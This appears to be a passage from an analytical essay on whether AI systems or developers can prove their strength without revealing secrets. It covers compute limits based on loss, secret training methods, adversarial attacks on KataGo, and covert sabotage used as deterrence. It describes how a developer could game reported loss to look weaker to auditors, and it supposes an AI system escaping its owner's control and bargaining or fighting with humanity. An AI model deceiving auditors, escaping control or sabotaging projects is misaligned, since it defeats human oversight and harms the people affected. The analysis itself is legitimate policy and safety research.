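Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not to pass them until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. The objections also affect how well B could use a loss figure to prove its strength to A.

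Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores are 22 points apart. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, finds a similar gap among models that anyone can download. Among those with equally good pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as at the frontier, though Ivanov isn't sure this holds for the leading companies' private models.

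*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as writing that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. Publishing its loss therefore helps a strong B show that it is at least that strong, but it doesn't help a weak B show that it has nothing more. Even if the loss suggests modest capability, A can't rule out that B has also done a great deal of reinforcement learning.

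Kaplan also objects that loss is easy to game. According to 机器之心, a developer could change how it ends pretraining, train the model partly for something other than predicting the next token, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Each would make the loss look worse without making the finished product worse. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. The developer would have to weaken the product or lie to get a worse capability score.

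These tricks suit a company that wants to look weaker to stay under a limit. A weak B in a dispute wants to look stronger, and could let the test text into its training data. Either way, A would need somebody to check the reported loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, so its loss would be infinite on any text containing one. They expect that auditors could catch such an obvious trick, but would need to read the training algorithms and data to catch subtler ones. B can publish its loss without revealing its method, but it may have to show the method to an auditor before A believes the figure.

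Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. More of the models' strength would also come from reinforcement learning, which the published figure does not measure.

### Training methods as secrets

A better training method still works after a rival learns about it, but the rival can then use it too. Suppose A and B have equally many computer chips, and each side's chance of winning a war is its share of the total useful computation. If B's method makes its chips two and a third times as productive, B's chance is 0.7. Once A copies the method, both chances are 0.5. If the two sides would split what peace saves equally, B gains from revealing the method to avoid a war only if its chance falls by less than 10 percentage points, and here it falls by 20. If the method made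 B's chips only one and a half times as productive, B would neither gain nor lose by revealing it.

Companies do treat their methods as capabilities that lose value when revealed. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by the evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose the cuts and to say whether they affected its findings.

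It isn't always clear in advance which information is dangerous to release. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, suspected that the removed evidence included Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside knowledge. If he was right, Anthropic withheld the figures in early November and published them in December, after OpenAI had released its own.

Methods seem to account for a growing share of AI companies' strength. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, often far fewer, and that outsiders had generally guessed higher. Kaplan says better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. Rivals can use satellite photographs to count data centres, but not to see the algorithms running in them.

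An agreement to slow down could add to this hidden strength. Larsen and colleagues warn that if companies limit the models they train but keep improving their algorithms, they will accumulate unused methods. Spies could steal these methods, or a company could break the agreement and catch up very quickly.

But B doesn't have to show its training method to prove what the method achieves. It can let A test the finished system, or let an evaluator study the method and report only the result. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with about as much access as its own risk assessors have. Two hostile governments would find it harder to agree on an evaluator. Even an evaluator with full access may not reach a clear conclusion, since METR and Anthropic's researchers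 were both unsure how to interpret much of the evidence that Anthropic removed. Still, keeping a valuable training method secret need not cause a war, because B can show its strength without revealing the method.

### A winning strategy against KataGo

A strategy is harder to keep secret while proving that it works. The best evidence on what a strategy loses when its target learns about it comes from experiments on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

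Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. The program trained to attack KataGo instead played against a fixed copy of it, and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies when looking ahead. An early version won by getting KataGo to end games too soon under a strict scoring rule. A later one let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save. The attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. People could learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

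KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training | 91 percent |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 81 percent |
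| A new program with a different kind of neural network | 78 percent |

Some of the defences worked against attacks the defenders had already seen. None held against the new attackers, and most of the reliable new attacks were further versions of the ring. The original strategy became much less effective once the defenders learned about it, but the underlying weakness remained. Retraining only taught these programs to avoid some of the positions in which they made the mistake, whereas a software patch can remove a flaw completely.

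If B's strength were a strategy of this kind, B might therefore lose less by revealing it than by revealing a flaw in A's radar software. B would lose the use of the strategy until it had trained a replacement, which would restore most of its advantage. In the first of the three tests, the replacement's win rate was only about 6 percentage points lower than the original attack's had been against the undefended program.

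B would also need a copy of its opponent that it could play against as often as it liked, as the researchers had. A would not supply one, and without it B might never find the replacement. The experiments are also old. A defender today could set AI agents to look for hundreds of variants before releasing a new version, so an attacker's win rate in 2024 is a poor guide to how long such a weakness would last now. Many plans also rely on a weakness that the opponent can fix once it knows about it. For example, a surprise attack in the south fails if A moves its army there.

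### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hidden sabotage is the strength that disclosure would damage most, and one well-known proposal relies on it to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a state came close to building AI far beyond human ability, its rivals would feel threatened enough to sabotage the project. Expecting this, no state would try to build such AI alone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on data centres.

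The covert end of this range has the problem that Green and Long described for secret weapons. Suppose A's project costs 20 and would be worth 100, and B can ruin it with probability *k*. A expects 100(1 − *k*) − 20 from going ahead, so it goes ahead unless it thinks *k* is above 0.8. B has hidden a program in A's training computers that would ruin the project 90 percent of the time. A doesn't know this, puts *k* at 0.5 and goes ahead. If B shows A the program, A removes it, *k* falls to perhaps 0.4, and A still goes ahead. B can therefore use the program to stop the project but not to deter A from starting it.

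Hendrycks and his co-authors have an answer in the other end of the range. A missile works just as well after A has seen it, and a large data centre is hard to hide. What A may doubt then is B's willingness to fire on a nuclear power, which B can't prove by displaying the missile. Missiles may also become less useful if training needs less computation, because a small project is easier to hide or to spread over several sites. (Kaplan says that computation is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need a great deal of it for experiments.)

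Another reply is that A doesn't need to know how B would get in. If B has shown on unrelated networks that it can break into almost anything, A may conclude that *k* is above 0.8 without learning where to look. The ability to produce exploits is a better deterrent than any one hidden program. But A could respond by disconnecting its training computers from outside networks, which would protect them against many methods at once.

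B can also sabotage A's project without deterring anyone. If A blames a failed training run on its own engineers, it will try again without fixing the weakness B exploited, and B can ruin the next run too. B gets the delay it wanted for as long as the secret lasts. But A never learns that it ought to stop, so both sides keep spending resources on a contest that a deterrent was supposed to prevent.

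### The argument for mostly secret strength

These cases are relevant to a more general argument that advanced AI systems would often fight when they could have settled:

1. Much of an advanced AI system's strength would be knowledge that its opponent lacks, such as software flaws, training methods and plans.
2. An opponent that learned this knowledge could remove most of the advantage.
3. The system could not prove its strength without revealing the knowledge.
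4. The opponent could not make a believable promise not to use what it learned.
5. The opponent would therefore underestimate the system and offer too little to prevent a war.

The growing importance of algorithms and Goldstein's expectation that such a conflict would be largely digital both support the claim that an advanced AI's strength would be mostly knowledge. But an AI system also needs chips and electricity, and in most wars it would need factories and weapons. Opponents can see and count many of these. An AI system that knows many flaws and plans also usually knows them because it is generally capable, and it can demonstrate that general capability. Nobody has measured how much of an AI system's strength would remain if an opponent learned all its secrets. The amount probably differs between a system that has just escaped its owner's control and one that runs a country's army.

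### Faster countermeasures and faster discovery

An opponent with good AI can repair a flaw, copy a method or retrain against a strategy sooner, which increases what B loses by revealing a secret. But that opponent is also more likely to find the secret unaided, which reduces the loss.

The earlier condition for revealing a flaw compared the strength B would lose, 100(*p* − *q*), with its share of the saving from peace, 20*a*. Let *f* be the chance that A would have found and countered the secret before the war anyway. B then loses its strength by revealing the secret only in the cases where A would not have found it, so B should reveal it if

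100(*p* − *q*)(1 − *f*) < 20*a*.

With *p* at 0.7 and an equal split of the saving, the threshold depends on how well A can respond.

| B's chance of winning once A knows the secret | B gains by revealing it if *f* is above |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 percent |
| 0.4 | 67 percent |
| 0.3 | 75 percent |

Faster countermeasures move B down the table only to a point, because A can at most remove the whole advantage. Faster discovery has no such limit until discovery is certain. If AI keeps improving at both, hardly any secret may eventually be worth a war.

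That point could be a long way off, because *f* covers only the time between the talks and the war. If outsiders find a third of all flaws each year, the chance that A finds a given flaw in the month before a war is about 3 percent. The loss from disclosure would therefore be the main factor in a short crisis, even when secrets don't last long by peacetime standards. B also has a reason to bring the crisis on sooner if A is likely to find the secret within a few years.

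### Proof, promises and mistaken confidence

The claim that strength can't be proved without weakening it is wrong for general ability and mostly wrong for training methods. For exploits, whether it holds depends on how many B can produce. The claim is most convincing for plans and hidden sabotage, because an opponent would learn from any useful proof what to guard against or where to search. An AI system that relied mainly on plans and hidden sabotage would be in nearly the same position as Japan in 1904.

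AI systems may also be able to make promises that human governments can't. Clifton suggests that two systems might bind themselves to a treaty by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry it out, and they might use conditional disclosure to exchange secrets safely. These methods would work best between AI systems, because a human government can't submit a copy of itself for inspection, and its next leader may not feel bound by what the last one agreed. So if an AI system's opponent is humanity, the obstacle to a safe exchange of secrets may be on the human side, even if the AI system has made itself trustworthy.

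An opponent may not underestimate an AI system even if it can't see the system's secrets. If A has watched B's system solve problems that no one else could, it has good reason to suspect that the system has also found flaws in A's defences. Once A puts the chance that B is weak below one third, it offers 60 and there is no war. A might even give in to a bluff, and Goldstein thinks bluffing could have an unusually large effect because what AI systems can do is so uncertain.

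Goldstein nevertheless expects people to be overconfident. Many doubt that AI systems could ever be independent agents, and may keep assuming that such systems will always obey. They would then see no reason to bargain and would in effect put their chance of winning at 1. In the example, if A is sure it will win, it expects 90 from a war and won't leave B more than 10. Even a weak B, with a 0.3 chance of winning, can expect 20 from fighting, so it would refuse and war would follow whether or not B had any secrets.
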